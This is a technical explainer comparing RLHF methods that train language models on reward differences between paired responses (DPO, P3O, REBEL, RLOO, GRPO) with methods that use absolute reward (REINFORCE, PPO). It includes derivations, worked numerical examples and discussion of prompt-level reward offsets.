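# Training language models on reward differences between paired responses versus absolute reward

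## What is the difference between training on reward differences and on absolute reward?

Language models that answer questions, summarise texts or write code usually go through a late stage of training in which a scoring procedure gives each response a number, the reward, and an algorithm changes the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The algorithm can try to raise the absolute reward (some papers write "pointwise reward"), which is the score of each response on its own. It can also train the model on the reward difference (also called relative reward), which is the score of one response minus the score of another response to the same prompt.

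Both kinds of training can start from the same scores and aim at the same final model, but they differ in how they handle the part of the reward that depends only on the prompt. Suppose summaries of one Reddit post get ten more points than summaries of another because of the post itself. Those points don't help choose between two summaries of the same post, and subtracting one summary's reward from the other's removes them. An algorithm that uses absolute reward has to estimate and subtract them, or they add noise to training.

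Pairing responses is often the algorithm designer's choice rather than a requirement of the data. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines the two options for the related problem of learning a reward function from numerical ratings. Both procedures use the same ratings. One minimises the squared error between the predicted and observed rating of each response. The other minimises the squared error between the predicted and observed difference in ratings, over pairs of responses to the same prompt. The paper also cites researchers who converted numerical ratings from GPT-4 into preference pairs. The standard recipe for training language models does the reverse, turning human comparisons into a score for each response.

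### From a Reddit post to a reward

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The product of these probabilities over a whole response is π(y|x), the probability of response y to prompt x. Seen as a probability distribution over whole responses, the model is a policy, the reinforcement-learning term for a rule that picks actions. Algorithms work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum over tokens:

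log π(y|x) = log π(y₁|x) + log π(y₂|x, y₁) + log π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) + …

Much of the evidence on reward differences comes from a single task, summarizing Reddit posts. The task is called TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"), after the label Reddit users put on summaries of their own posts. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) introduced the version that later papers use. Its dataset has 123,169 posts, filtered from about 3 million, each with a summary by its author of 24 to 48 tokens. About 5% of the posts are held out for validation. In one post, a 20-year-old asks for tips before a first date at the beach. The model has to write a summary of fewer than 48 tokens that conveys the post to somebody who cannot read it. Paid labelers picked the better summary from each pair, and the released dataset holds 64,832 of these comparisons. The labels are noisy. Labelers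 agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

The comparisons serve to train a reward model, a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number, r(x,y), for a post and a summary. The link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write in terms of the score gap:

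P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

When two summaries have the same reward score, the labeler is equally likely to choose either. When the scores differ by 1, the labeler picks the higher-scoring summary 73% of the time, and when they differ by 2, 88%. Training the reward model means minimising −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)) over the dataset, where x is the prompt, y_w is the summary the labeler chose and y_l is the one the labeler rejected. Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only score differences matter in this formula. Adding the same amount to the score of every response to a given prompt therefore doesn't change the loss.

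In the standard recipe, the feedback is relative regardless of how the policy is later trained. But the reward model gives each response a single score, and "absolute" and "relative" describe how policy training uses that score.

Stiennon and colleagues trained on absolute reward. They measured win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's output to a fixed alternative, here the Reddit author's own summary. Their model with 1.3 billion parameters reached 61%, against 43% for a model about ten times its size that had only learned to imitate the authors' summaries. Some of the gain came from length, because the trained models wrote longer summaries. Controlling for this lowered their win rates by about 5 percentage points. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reproduced the pipeline with Pythia models of several sizes.

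### The common goal

Pure reward maximisation would drag the policy towards odd texts that the reward model happens to overrate. The usual objective therefore includes a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from a fixed reference policy π_ref, normally the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning on human-written examples:

maximise E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The expectation is over prompts and the policy's own responses to them. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over those responses. A large β keeps the policy near the reference. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and keeps its summaries close to those the reward model was trained on.

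This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues take over from earlier work:

π⋆(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The partition function Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) over all possible responses y to the prompt x. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a post has only three possible summaries, A, B and C, with rewards 2, 1 and 0. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and β = 1. Then Z = 0.2e² + 0.3e + 0.5 ≈ 2.793, and log Z ≈ 1.027.

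| Summary | Reward | Reference probability | Best probability | Log-ratio under the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.2 | 0.529 | 0.973 |
| B | 1 | 0.3 | 0.292 | −0.027 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.179 | −1.027 |

The best policy gives summary B slightly less probability than the reference policy does, even though B's reward is above the reference average of 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.7, because A's probability rises so much. With β = 10, the best policy stays closer to the reference, and A's probability would rise only to 0.227. For real summaries, nobody can compute Z this way, since the sum runs over every possible token sequence.

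### REINFORCE and PPO

The simplest way to climb towards this goal is REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method. The algorithm samples a response from the current policy, scores it, and moves the parameters in the direction that raises the response's log-probability, by an amount proportional to the score minus a baseline b:

gradient = E[(r(x,y) − b) · ∇ log π(y|x)]

To include the KL penalty, one subtracts β times the log-ratio from r(x,y). Lambert shows that if the baseline b does not depend on the response, its contribution averages to zero, so it can reduce the noise of the gradient without changing its expected direction. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argues for treating the whole response as one action and describes a baseline that takes little compute, the moving average of all rewards so far. That average corrects for the general level of the scores but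 not for offsets that differ between prompts, because it is the same for every prompt. In the example, the ideal baseline is close to 0.7, the expected reward for this post. Subtracting it leaves the advantage, which at the start of training is 1.3 for A, 0.3 for B and −0.7 for C.

PPO (proximal policy optimization) estimates the prompt-only part with a second neural network. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues designed the method for simulated robots and Atari games (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017). When PPO is applied to language models, each token is an action. A value network predicts, from the prompt and the tokens so far, the reward still to come, and PPO uses these predictions to compute an advantage for every token. PPO also clips its updates, using the ratio between a token's probability under the current policy and its probability under the policy that generated the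 data. A token with a positive advantage contributes no further gradient once this ratio rises above 1 + ε, and a token with a negative advantage contributes none once it falls below 1 − ε (with ε = 0.2, say). Training uses a lot of memory because it may need four large models: the policy, the reference policy, the value network and the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues used a value network of the same size as the policy and initialised it from the reward model.

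Papers that propose training on reward differences usually compare their method with PPO, which combines absolute reward with token-level credit, clipping and a value network that may be poorly trained. Because PPO has all these other features, beating it does not show that differences are better than absolute reward. In the robot tasks of Schulman and colleagues, some limit on the size of updates was essential, and clipping worked best. The average normalised score was 0.82 with the best clipping setting, 0.62 to 0.74 with a penalty on moving away from the previous policy instead, and −0.39 with neither. But in language-model training, Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping took effect less than 5% of the time. They also report that a plain policy gradient, still on absolute reward, beat PPO's win rate by 3.2% to 20.3% across their datasets and models, including TL;DR.

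### DPO and preference labels

DPO (direct preference optimization) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turn the formula for the best policy around, so that the reward stands alone:

r(x,y) = β log(π⋆(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

They then put this expression into the Bradley–Terry model. Only the difference between two rewards appears there, and β log Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels. What is left is a loss on the policy itself:

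−log σ( β log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) )

Each training example for this loss has a prompt, two responses and a preference label, which records which response is better but not by how much. The pair A and B gets the same label as the pair A and C, although the reward gap is twice as large in the pair with C. DPO does weight pairs unequally during training, but it computes the weights from the policy's current log-ratios, giving more weight to pairs that the policy orders wrongly.

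### Three things called "relative"

The literature uses "relative" for at least three kinds of training signal, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

- **A preference label as the training target.** This is DPO.
- **A reward difference as the weight on a policy gradient.** Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, propose this under the name P3O. The algorithm samples two responses, raises the log-probability of the one with the higher reward and lowers that of the other, in proportion to the gap. Before clipping and corrections for slightly outdated samples, the gradient for a pair is ½ (r(x,y) − r(x,y′)) · ∇[log π(y|x) − log π(y′|x)].
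- **A reward difference as a regression target.** REBEL, from Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, adjusts the policy until the difference between two log-ratios matches the difference between two rewards, divided by β. Its formulas contain a step size η in place of β, and η plays the part of 1/β.

Only methods that use the size of the gap, as a weight or as a regression target, train on reward differences in the strict sense. DPO is a useful comparison because it uses pairs but not the size of the gap. Published descriptions blur this distinction. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) groups preferences and reward differences together as "relative rewards", which suits its aim of fitting a policy to the absolute reward of single responses. Lambert lists REBEL among the variants of DPO and describes it as adding a margin from a reward model to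 preference pairs. This description is right about the extra information, but the REBEL loss takes two reward scores instead of a preference label.

Methods also differ in how they use the reward, regardless of whether they train on differences or absolute values. In policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE, PPO and P3O, the reward scales each update to the policy, and the updates repeat with fresh samples. In REBEL, which is a policy-fitting method, the reward sets a target for the log-ratios, and the error is zero once they reach it. Absolute reward can be used in either way.

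### One pair under five objectives

Suppose the algorithm draws summaries A and B from the example at the start of training, when the policy still equals the reference and so all log-ratios are zero. The weights in the table omit a common factor of ½.

| Training signal | What A and B contribute | Treatment of the prompt-only part |
|---|---|---|
| Preference label (DPO) | "A is better than B" | Cancels within the pair |
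| Difference as gradient weight (P3O) | +1 on A, −1 on B | Cancels within the pair |
| Difference as regression target (REBEL) | Log-ratio of A minus log-ratio of B should equal 1 | Cancels within the pair |
| Absolute reward as gradient weight (REINFORCE with an ideal baseline) | +1.3 on A, +0.3 on B | Needs an estimate of the expected reward, 0.7 |
| Absolute reward as regression target | Log-ratio of A should equal 0.973, log-ratio of B −0.027 | Needs log Z, 1.027 |

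If all three rewards were 10 points higher, the label and both differences would not change. The absolute methods would also give the same numbers, but only after their estimates were updated to 10.7 for the expected reward and 11.027 for log Z. REINFORCE with no baseline would give A and B weights of 12 and 11 and push strongly toward both.

REINFORCE raises B's probability because B's advantage is positive. P3O lowers it because B was sampled with A. If B had been paired with C instead, its weight would have been +1. Whether a single pair raises or lowers a response's probability therefore depends on which other response happens to be sampled with it.

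A single pair constrains the policy less under the difference target than under the absolute targets. A policy with log-ratios of 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B satisfies the difference target exactly, and it is a valid policy, with probabilities of about 0.330, 0.182 and 0.488 for A, B and C. It is not the best policy, but detecting the error requires a pair that includes C. The absolute targets rule it out from A and B alone, but they require log Z, which depends on every summary the model could have written.

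## Does the absolute level of a learned reward carry information?

Adding 5 to every reward in the running example changes the scores of summaries A, B and C from 2, 1 and 0 to 7, 6 and 5. The gaps between them stay the same, so the Bradley–Terry loss does too. Collecting more comparisons of these summaries therefore provides no evidence about whether their scores should be around 1 or around 6. A reward model can also learn a different level for every post.

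Wu and colleagues base their case against PPO on this fact. They call two reward functions equivalent when r(x,y) − r′(x,y) = δ(x). The prompt-level offset δ(x) can vary between prompts but is the same for every response to one prompt. Rafailov and colleagues had given the same definition a few months earlier and called the problem well known. Because of this offset, comparing scores across prompts is unsafe. If a summary of another post scores 3, it beats A under the first set of scores and loses to A under the second, and both sets fit the labelers' data equally well. Wu and colleagues therefore treat δ(x) as noise that a good algorithm should filter out.

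### Levels set by convention

Developers set the reward's level, usually with one number for the whole dataset. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, shifts the reward model so that the labelers' demonstrations have an average reward of 0. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* does the same with the reference summaries in TL;DR. According to *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025), most open-source PPO code subtracts a dataset-wide mean and divides by a dataset-wide standard deviation. These adjustments don't remove offsets that differ between prompts. The division can make those offsets more harmful, because large offsets inflate the standard deviation and so shrink the useful reward gaps between responses to the same prompt.

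A convention can also set the zero point separately for each prompt. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) adds a penalty on the square of the sum of the two scores in each training pair, which pulls their midpoint towards zero. This was needed because the paper combines several reward models by taking the lowest score for each response. If one model scores responses A and B at 2 and 1 and another scores them at 11 and 13, the lowest score always comes from the first model, and the second model's opposite ranking has no effect. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) uses the same penalty for a reward model that grades mathematical reasoning. With this penalty, zero roughly represents the midpoint between the responses that happened to be in the training pair.

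### The theorem on PPO

Wu and colleagues call an algorithm invariant if, on a fixed set of prompts and responses, any two equivalent reward functions produce identical policy updates. Their theorem is that P3O and DPO are invariant and PPO is not, "given the same initialization of V", where V is the value network.

The first half holds for P3O because it weights its gradient by r(x,y) − r(x,y′), so δ(x) cancels. For DPO, the proof uses an online version in which the reward model labels fresh pairs, choosing y over y′ with probability σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)), so δ(x) cancels there too.

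In the simplest case for PPO, a response is a single token and the advantage is r(x,y) − V(x). Suppose the value network correctly predicts the example's expected reward of 0.7. Adding 5 to every reward without changing the value network raises the advantages of A, B and C from 1.3, 0.3 and −0.7 to 6.3, 5.3 and 4.3. An update on a sample of C, the worst summary, then raises C's probability. The advantages return to their original values only if the value network's prediction also rises by 5.

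In longer responses, the offset can affect some tokens more than others, because PPO passes the reward back from the last token and multiplies it at each step by the product of two settings, λ and γ. If the product is 1, every token receives the full offset, but if it is 0.95, a token 50 steps from the end receives about 8% of it.

### What the theorem leaves out

The proof changes the reward and holds the value network fixed, so it describes a single update and provides little evidence about the final result of training.

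An offset acts like a baseline with its sign reversed, so it also averages out of the gradient. It contributes δ(x) · Σ ∇π(y|x), summed over all responses, and this sum is 0 because the probabilities always add up to 1. Wu and colleagues use this identity to derive P3O. The offset does change the noise in the gradient estimate. For instance, the example policy could have one adjustable logit per summary (the number that a softmax turns into a probability), with the gradient for A's logit estimated from one sampled summary. With the correct baseline of 0.7, the estimate has a mean of 0.26 and a standard deviation of 0.40. If the rewards are 5 points higher and the baseline stays at 0.7, the mean is still 0.26 but the standard deviation is 2.39, so the algorithm would need about 36 times as many samples for the same precision. With PPO's clipping, the means are not exactly equal, because the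 clipping rule depends on the sign of the advantage, but clipping seldom takes effect in language-model training.

A well-fitted value network also removes the noise, because its predictions rise by δ(x) along with the rewards. But a good fit can be hard to get, as Rafailov and colleagues warn in their analysis of PPO.

How poorly the value network fits at the start depends on how it is initialised. The theorem assumes that two equivalent rewards begin with the same V, which is unfavourable to PPO. InstructGPT's developers initialised the value network from the reward model, and Lambert describes this as the established standard. A value network copied from a shifted reward model starts out shifted too, so the theorem's assumption would not normally hold.

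A reward model is a poor starting point for the value network, though. It learns to score finished responses, and *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) found that it tends to give lower scores at earlier tokens, where the response is still incomplete, which makes the advantages there too high. To correct this, the paper trains the value network to convergence on responses from a fixed policy before the main training starts. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* shows the same pattern on TL;DR, with negative initial values at most tokens before the last. Some evidence suggests that better pretraining of the value network matters most early on. In *S3AC* (2026), a value network pretrained on responses from policies of several strengths predicted better at first than one pretrained only on the initial policy's responses, but the gap narrowed as the second network adapted.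 The two networks also had different amounts of pretraining data.

So offsets hurt finite training, although they do not change its objective. A run that is short or has a badly fitted value network can waste many of its updates on δ(x).

### Removing the offset and keeping PPO

Wu and colleagues' experiments can't show how large this damage is, because P3O differs from PPO in several other ways. Offsets may not have affected their PPO baseline on TL;DR. They followed the implementation in trlX, a library for this kind of training, and Weights & Biases' *Learning to Summarize using trlx* describes a reward normalisation that subtracts the reference summary's score. Subtracting that score for each post would cancel δ(x), but Wu and colleagues don't say whether they did this.

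A better test keeps PPO and changes only the reward. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, came close to running one. Before training, they sampled up to five responses to each prompt from the supervised fine-tuned model, scored them with the reward model and stored the scores. During training, the reward for a new response was its own score minus the average stored score for that prompt:

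contrastive reward = r(x,y) − mean of r(x, y_stored)

The subtraction cancels any reward offset δ(x) that depends only on the prompt. The subtracted amount also depends only on the prompt, so it cannot change which policy is best. This version keeps PPO's value network, token-level credit and clipping, so if it beats ordinary PPO, the gain should come from easier training.

It did beat PPO, with Llama 7B as the base model. The human-assisted margin in the table is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and three people decided the cases where its judgments were inconsistent or tied. UltraRM and PairRM are public reward models that were not used in training.

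| Dataset | Human-assisted margin over PPO | UltraRM win rate over PPO | PairRM win rate over PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dialogue (harmless / helpful) | 17.7 / 23.0 points | 54.4% | 77.2% |
| TL;DR | 28.0 points | 74.0% | 75.5% |
| PKU safety data | 6.1 points | 51.8% | 76.3% |

The direction of the effect is consistent, but its size is very uncertain. UltraRM shows almost no margin on two of the three datasets where PairRM shows a very large one. The human-assisted figures for TL;DR rest on 100 posts, so the sampling error is around 18 points either way, and the printed wins, ties and losses add up to 103%. The paper's tables are also inconsistent in places: the margin on helpful dialogue is 18.5 points in a second table, and UltraRM's win rate on TL;DR is 80%.

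More stored responses generally helped. On TL;DR, the human-assisted margin was 3 points with one stored response, 15 with three and 28 with five. A single response is enough to cancel δ(x), but its score stays fixed throughout training and can introduce a new prompt-level offset. If the one stored summary is unusually good, for example, every new summary of that post starts with a penalty. Averaging five scores makes this offset smaller. With UltraRM, the trend on TL;DR was weaker, with win rates of 74%, 81% and 80%.

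Some details confound this test. Shen and colleagues found that dividing rewards by their running standard deviation, a common step in PPO, hindered learning. They instead multiplied rewards by the running mean of the original reward divided by the running mean of the contrastive reward, and it is unclear whether they also dropped the old scaling for ordinary PPO. The new factor also makes training depend on the absolute level of the reward again. Adding a constant to every raw score changes the factor's numerator and therefore the effective learning rate, so the full method is not invariant in Wu and colleagues' sense. The value network probably puts the method at a disadvantage, because it is initialized from the reward model and so starts at the level of the raw scores, while the contrastive reward starts near zero.

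Shen and colleagues also argue that contrastive rewards penalise cases where the reward model is uncertain. They prove that, for rewards of 0 or 1, the expected contrastive reward shrinks as the reward model's error rate grows. It doesn't follow that the policy learns to avoid responses the reward model is uncertain about, because the same term is subtracted from the reward of every new response to the prompt.

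Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) got a different result in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. When they trained a small PaLM 2 model with PPO on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, centring the reward by itself made no difference to performance. Their runs lasted 20,000 steps, which they found long enough to converge in all cases. That gives a value network time to learn the offsets, so the two results may be compatible. But the models and the centring also differed, and nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

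### Rewards with a meaningful level

The identifiability argument applies to rewards learned from comparisons, but many rewards come from other sources. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveys the main kinds, which make up the first four rows of the table below.

| Source of the reward | What fixes the level | What a score means on its own |
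|---|---|---|
| Unit tests or an answer checker | The test | Passed or failed, or a numeric test score |
| Classifier trained on right/wrong labels | The labels | Estimated probability of being right |
| Regression on ratings | The rating scale | Predicted rating |
| Bradley–Terry model | Nothing in the loss | Nothing guaranteed |
| Bradley–Terry score minus a reference response's score | The choice of reference | Margin over that reference |

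The last row is the approach of Wang and colleagues, who need it because they transform the reward before training on it. They use log σ(r(x,y) − r_ref(x)), where r_ref(x) is the score of a response that counts as good enough. For helpfulness, they estimated it as the 85th percentile of the scores of 64 sampled responses to the prompt. The log-sigmoid flattens out at high scores, so the policy gains little from improving a response that is already good. This nonlinearity makes the level of the reward matter. If we apply log σ to the scores in the example without subtracting r_ref(x), A is ahead of B by 0.19 when they score 2 and 1, but by only 0.0016 when they score 7 and 6.

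Uses outside policy training may also need the reward's absolute level. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) says that routing and safety gating need a calibrated confidence for a single response, and that Bradley–Terry scores require an extra calibration step to provide it.

But the absolute level of a learned reward can carry information about quality even when the loss leaves it free. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) used six reward models to pick the best 30% of responses from a pool covering many prompts. On a human helpfulness scale from 0 to 4, the sets selected by raw score averaged between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 expected from random selection. They then subtracted each prompt's average score on separately sampled responses, much as Shen and colleagues do. This kept the ranking within each prompt the same, but the selected sets got worse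 for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The three models trained on pairwise preferences with the Bradley–Terry loss lost 0.15 to 0.33 points, at least as much as most of the models trained on ratings. The level is presumably informative because one network scores every prompt, so a flaw it has learned to penalize, such as a missed instruction, lowers the score wherever it occurs.

Training directly on the absolute level improves it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fitted small Qwen3 models to ratings, with and without a term that matches each prompt's average score to its average rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model trained with the term selected responses rated 0.12 points higher, but it was slightly worse at ranking responses within a prompt, with 75.3% of pairs correct against 76.1%. So δ(x) is not always just noise.

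### What a policy could do with the level

Even if a reward's absolute level is meaningful, it doesn't change how an ordinary policy should respond. Rafailov and colleagues prove that equivalent rewards have the same best policy under the KL penalty. In the example, adding 5 to the rewards multiplies Z and each summary's term in it by e⁵, so the best probabilities don't change. The level also doesn't matter if the policy isn't flexible enough to reach this optimum. Adding δ(x) to the reward raises the objective by the average of δ(x) over the prompts. The policy doesn't choose the prompts, so this increase is the same for every policy, including those a small network can represent.

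Suppose all of a model's solutions to one programming problem fail the tests and get a reward of 0, while all of its solutions to another pass and get 1. These rewards show how well the model does on each problem, but they give no basis for making one solution to a problem more likely than another. The people training the model can still use them, for instance by dropping both problems or collecting human solutions to the first. Training a model to decline to answer also depends on reward differences, because "I don't know" is one more response to the same prompt, and its reward is compared with that of a wrong answer.

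The argument fails when the policy influences which prompts come next. In a conversation, the user's second message depends on the model's first reply, so an offset attached to the second message raises or lowers the reward for that reply. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) covers the general case of decisions made in sequence. In that case, the only additive changes that preserve the best policy for every reward and environment are those in the form of potential shaping, where a bonus for reaching a state is balanced by a penalty for leaving it. The problem doesn't arise when summarising a Reddit post, which takes one turn, but it does when a reward model scores each turn of a long dialogue separately.

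## How does a second response replace a learned baseline?

P3O samples a second response to the same prompt and uses its reward as the baseline, so it doesn't need PPO's value network. A single reward is a noisy estimate of the expected reward, but it is correct on average.

### Deriving the pairwise gradient

Wu and colleagues start from REINFORCE without a baseline. For a single prompt, which the notation leaves out, the gradient of the expected reward is

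∇J = Σ_y r(y) ∇π(y)

Subtracting a baseline leaves this gradient unchanged, and the baseline they choose is the expected reward:

∇J = Σ_y [r(y) − Σ_y′ π(y′) r(y′)] ∇π(y)

The probabilities π(y′) add up to 1, so r(y) is equal to Σ_y′ π(y′) r(y). This puts both rewards under one double sum:

∇J = Σ_y Σ_y′ π(y′) [r(y) − r(y′)] ∇π(y)

Because ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y), the double sum is an expectation over two independent samples from the policy:

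∇J = E[(r(y) − r(y′)) ∇log π(y)]

At this point the update acts only on y, and y′ merely supplies the baseline. But the two samples are interchangeable, so one can swap their names and average the two versions:

∇J = ½ E[(r(y) − r(y′)) (∇log π(y) − ∇log π(y′))]

This is the pairwise policy gradient, which involves no approximation and has the same expected value as REINFORCE. Wu and colleagues note that it resembles an earlier pairwise gradient for search ranking, and they add clipping and a KL penalty.

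In the running example, summaries A, B and C have rewards 2, 1 and 0 and probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The table shows what each possible pair contributes to the gradient for A's logit.

| Pair | Probability | Contribution to the gradient for A's logit |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.12 | 0.5 |
| A and C | 0.20 | 1 |
| B and C | 0.30 | 0 |
| The same summary twice | 0.38 | 0 |

The average is 0.06 + 0.20 = 0.26, the same as REINFORCE gives with the exact baseline of 0.7. The last step of the derivation lowers the variance of the estimate from 0.26 to 0.16 using the same two samples.

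P3O subtracts the KL penalty from each reward, as REINFORCE does, before it takes the difference. At the best policy, the adjusted rewards of A, B and C all equal 1.027, which is log Z, so every pair has a difference of zero. A policy that reaches the optimum stays there whichever pairs the algorithm draws.

### Reusing slightly old samples

Generating text is slow, so it pays to take several gradient steps on one batch of responses. After the first step, the responses come from an older policy, π_old. P3O corrects for this with the importance ratio w(y) = π(y)/π_old(y):

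∇J = ½ E_old[(r(y) − r(y′)) · w(y) w(y′) · (∇log π(y) − ∇log π(y′))]

Both ratios appear because the reward of y′ estimates the current policy's expected reward, so the weight of y′ needs correcting too. Each ratio is for a whole response and is the product of its token ratios, so small changes compound. If every token of a 48-token summary becomes 1% more likely, the ratio for the summary is 1.61, and the product for two such summaries is 2.6. PPO's ratios for single tokens would still be 1.01.

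Wu and colleagues propose two ways of limiting the updates. One, separate clipping, treats the reward difference as PPO treats an advantage. Each response has its own term, (r(y) − r(y′)) · w(y′) · w(y). The algorithm holds the first two factors fixed and applies PPO's clipping rule to w(y).

Joint clipping depends only on the relative log-probability of the two responses, log(π(y)/π(y′)). It stops the update for both responses once this quantity has moved by ε towards the response with the higher reward.

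Suppose ε = 0.2 and the pair A and B start with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3, so A is 0.667 times as likely as B. Under separate clipping, training stops raising A's probability and lowering B's once each reaches 0.24. Under joint clipping, both changes stop once A is 0.814 times as likely as B, for instance at probabilities of 0.22 and 0.27. Joint clipping is tighter here, but it doesn't limit changes that multiply both probabilities by the same factor.

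On TL;DR, joint clipping gave the better balance between reward and distance from the reference policy, and Wu and colleagues used it in their head-to-head tests. They also ran the method without clipping on Anthropic's dialogue data. Clipping improved the balance, mostly early in training and at higher learning rates, and slightly lowered the final reward.

### RLOO and GRPO already train on differences

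Other methods produce the same gradient but are not described as pairwise. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) dates from 2019, and Ahmadian and colleagues applied it to language-model training in 2024. It samples G responses to a prompt and gives each one a baseline equal to the average reward of the other G − 1. Lambert notes that the gradient is unbiased because each response's own reward is excluded from its baseline.

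With two samples, the baseline for y is r(y′) and the baseline for y′ is r(y). The RLOO estimate is

½ [(r(y) − r(y′)) ∇log π(y) + (r(y′) − r(y)) ∇log π(y′)]

and this is P3O's gradient for fresh samples, term by term. With more samples, one can write out the leave-one-out averages and collect the terms for each pair. The RLOO estimate turns out to be the average of P3O's pairwise estimate over all G(G − 1)/2 pairs in the group.

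GRPO (group relative policy optimization) came out in 2024 for training on mathematical problems and is now the standard starting point for that kind of work. It subtracts the mean reward of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

advantage of response i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

The group mean includes the response's own reward, but this only scales the advantage by a constant, which the learning rate can absorb. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that subtracting the mean of a group of G responses gives the leave-one-out advantage multiplied by (G − 1)/G. If responses A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the group mean is 1 and the centred rewards are 1, 0 and −1. These are 2/3 of the leave-one-out advantages, which are 1.5, 0 and −1.5.

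In a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation turns any gap between the rewards into +1 and −1, so two-sample GRPO uses only the order of the two rewards, as DPO does. In larger groups, the division preserves the relative sizes of the gaps but not their overall scale.

Although RLOO and GRPO take a separate score for each response, as PPO does, adding δ(x) to every reward for a prompt changes nothing in either method, so they are invariant in the same sense as P3O. For policy gradients, the main choice is therefore between a baseline that a network learns across many prompts and one sampled afresh for each prompt. Apart from GRPO's division by the standard deviation, RLOO and GRPO differ mostly in implementation. Lambert points out that GRPO usually has the KL penalty as a separate term in the loss and uses PPO's clipping, while RLOO subtracts the penalty from the reward.

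### The noise in a sampled baseline

Let σ² be the variance of the reward among responses to one prompt. With an exact baseline, the advantage of a random response has variance σ². If the baseline is instead the average reward of G − 1 other responses, that average has variance σ²/(G − 1). The samples are independent, so the two variances add to σ² · G/(G − 1). In the running example, σ² is 0.61.

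| Responses per prompt | Variance of the baseline | Variance of the advantage | Relative to an exact baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 1.22 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 1.33 |
| 8 | 0.09 | 0.70 | 1.14 |
| 16 | 0.04 | 0.65 | 1.07 |

Replacing the exact baseline with a second response doubles the variance of the advantage and roughly doubles the variance of the gradient estimate. For A's logit, the estimate from two responses has a variance of 0.080 with the exact baseline and 0.162 with the pairwise difference.

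A value network is never exact, though. If its prediction for a prompt is off by e, the mean squared error of the baseline is e², so the network is a better baseline than a single partner response only when e is smaller than σ, which is 0.78 in the example. To be better than the average of 15 other responses, its error would have to be below 0.20. If the network hasn't yet learned prompt-level offsets of several points, its error will be much larger than either limit. This is the strongest argument for P3O over PPO, and it applies equally to RLOO.

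The extra noise may also matter less than the doubling suggests. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each step, so noisy gradients rarely do much damage. They tested this by varying PPO's λ, which trades noise for bias. At λ = 1, PPO uses the full observed reward, and at lower values it relies more on the value network's predictions for unfinished responses. With Llama 7B on Anthropic's dialogues, the training reward was highest at λ = 1 and fell as λ decreased. The run at λ = 1 still had a learned baseline, so the experiment shows only that training can tolerate noise in general.

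Group size also competes with the number of prompts. Suppose each training step can afford N responses, which cover N/G prompts. Let u² be the variance of the true gradient between prompts and v² the noise from one response with an exact baseline. The variance of the whole step is then roughly

(1/N) · (G u² + v² · G/(G − 1))

Large groups reduce the second term but increase the first, because the step uses fewer prompts. The minimum is at G = 1 + v/u. If the noise within a prompt is about as large as the variation between prompts, pairs are best, and groups of 16 are best only if v is 15 times u. Wu and colleagues faced the same choice when they compared P3O with PPO. They gave both methods the same number of responses, so P3O used half as many prompts.

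### Groups with equal rewards

When all responses in a group have the same reward, every difference is zero and the group has no effect on the policy. In the running example, this happens in 38% of pairs. With an exact baseline, these pairs would still contribute to training. For example, two copies of C would each get an advantage of −0.7.

Reward models seldom give two different summaries exactly the same score, so the problem is mild on TL;DR. It is serious when an automatic checker marks answers right (1) or wrong (0). If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that all G answers get the same mark is

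p^G + (1 − p)^G

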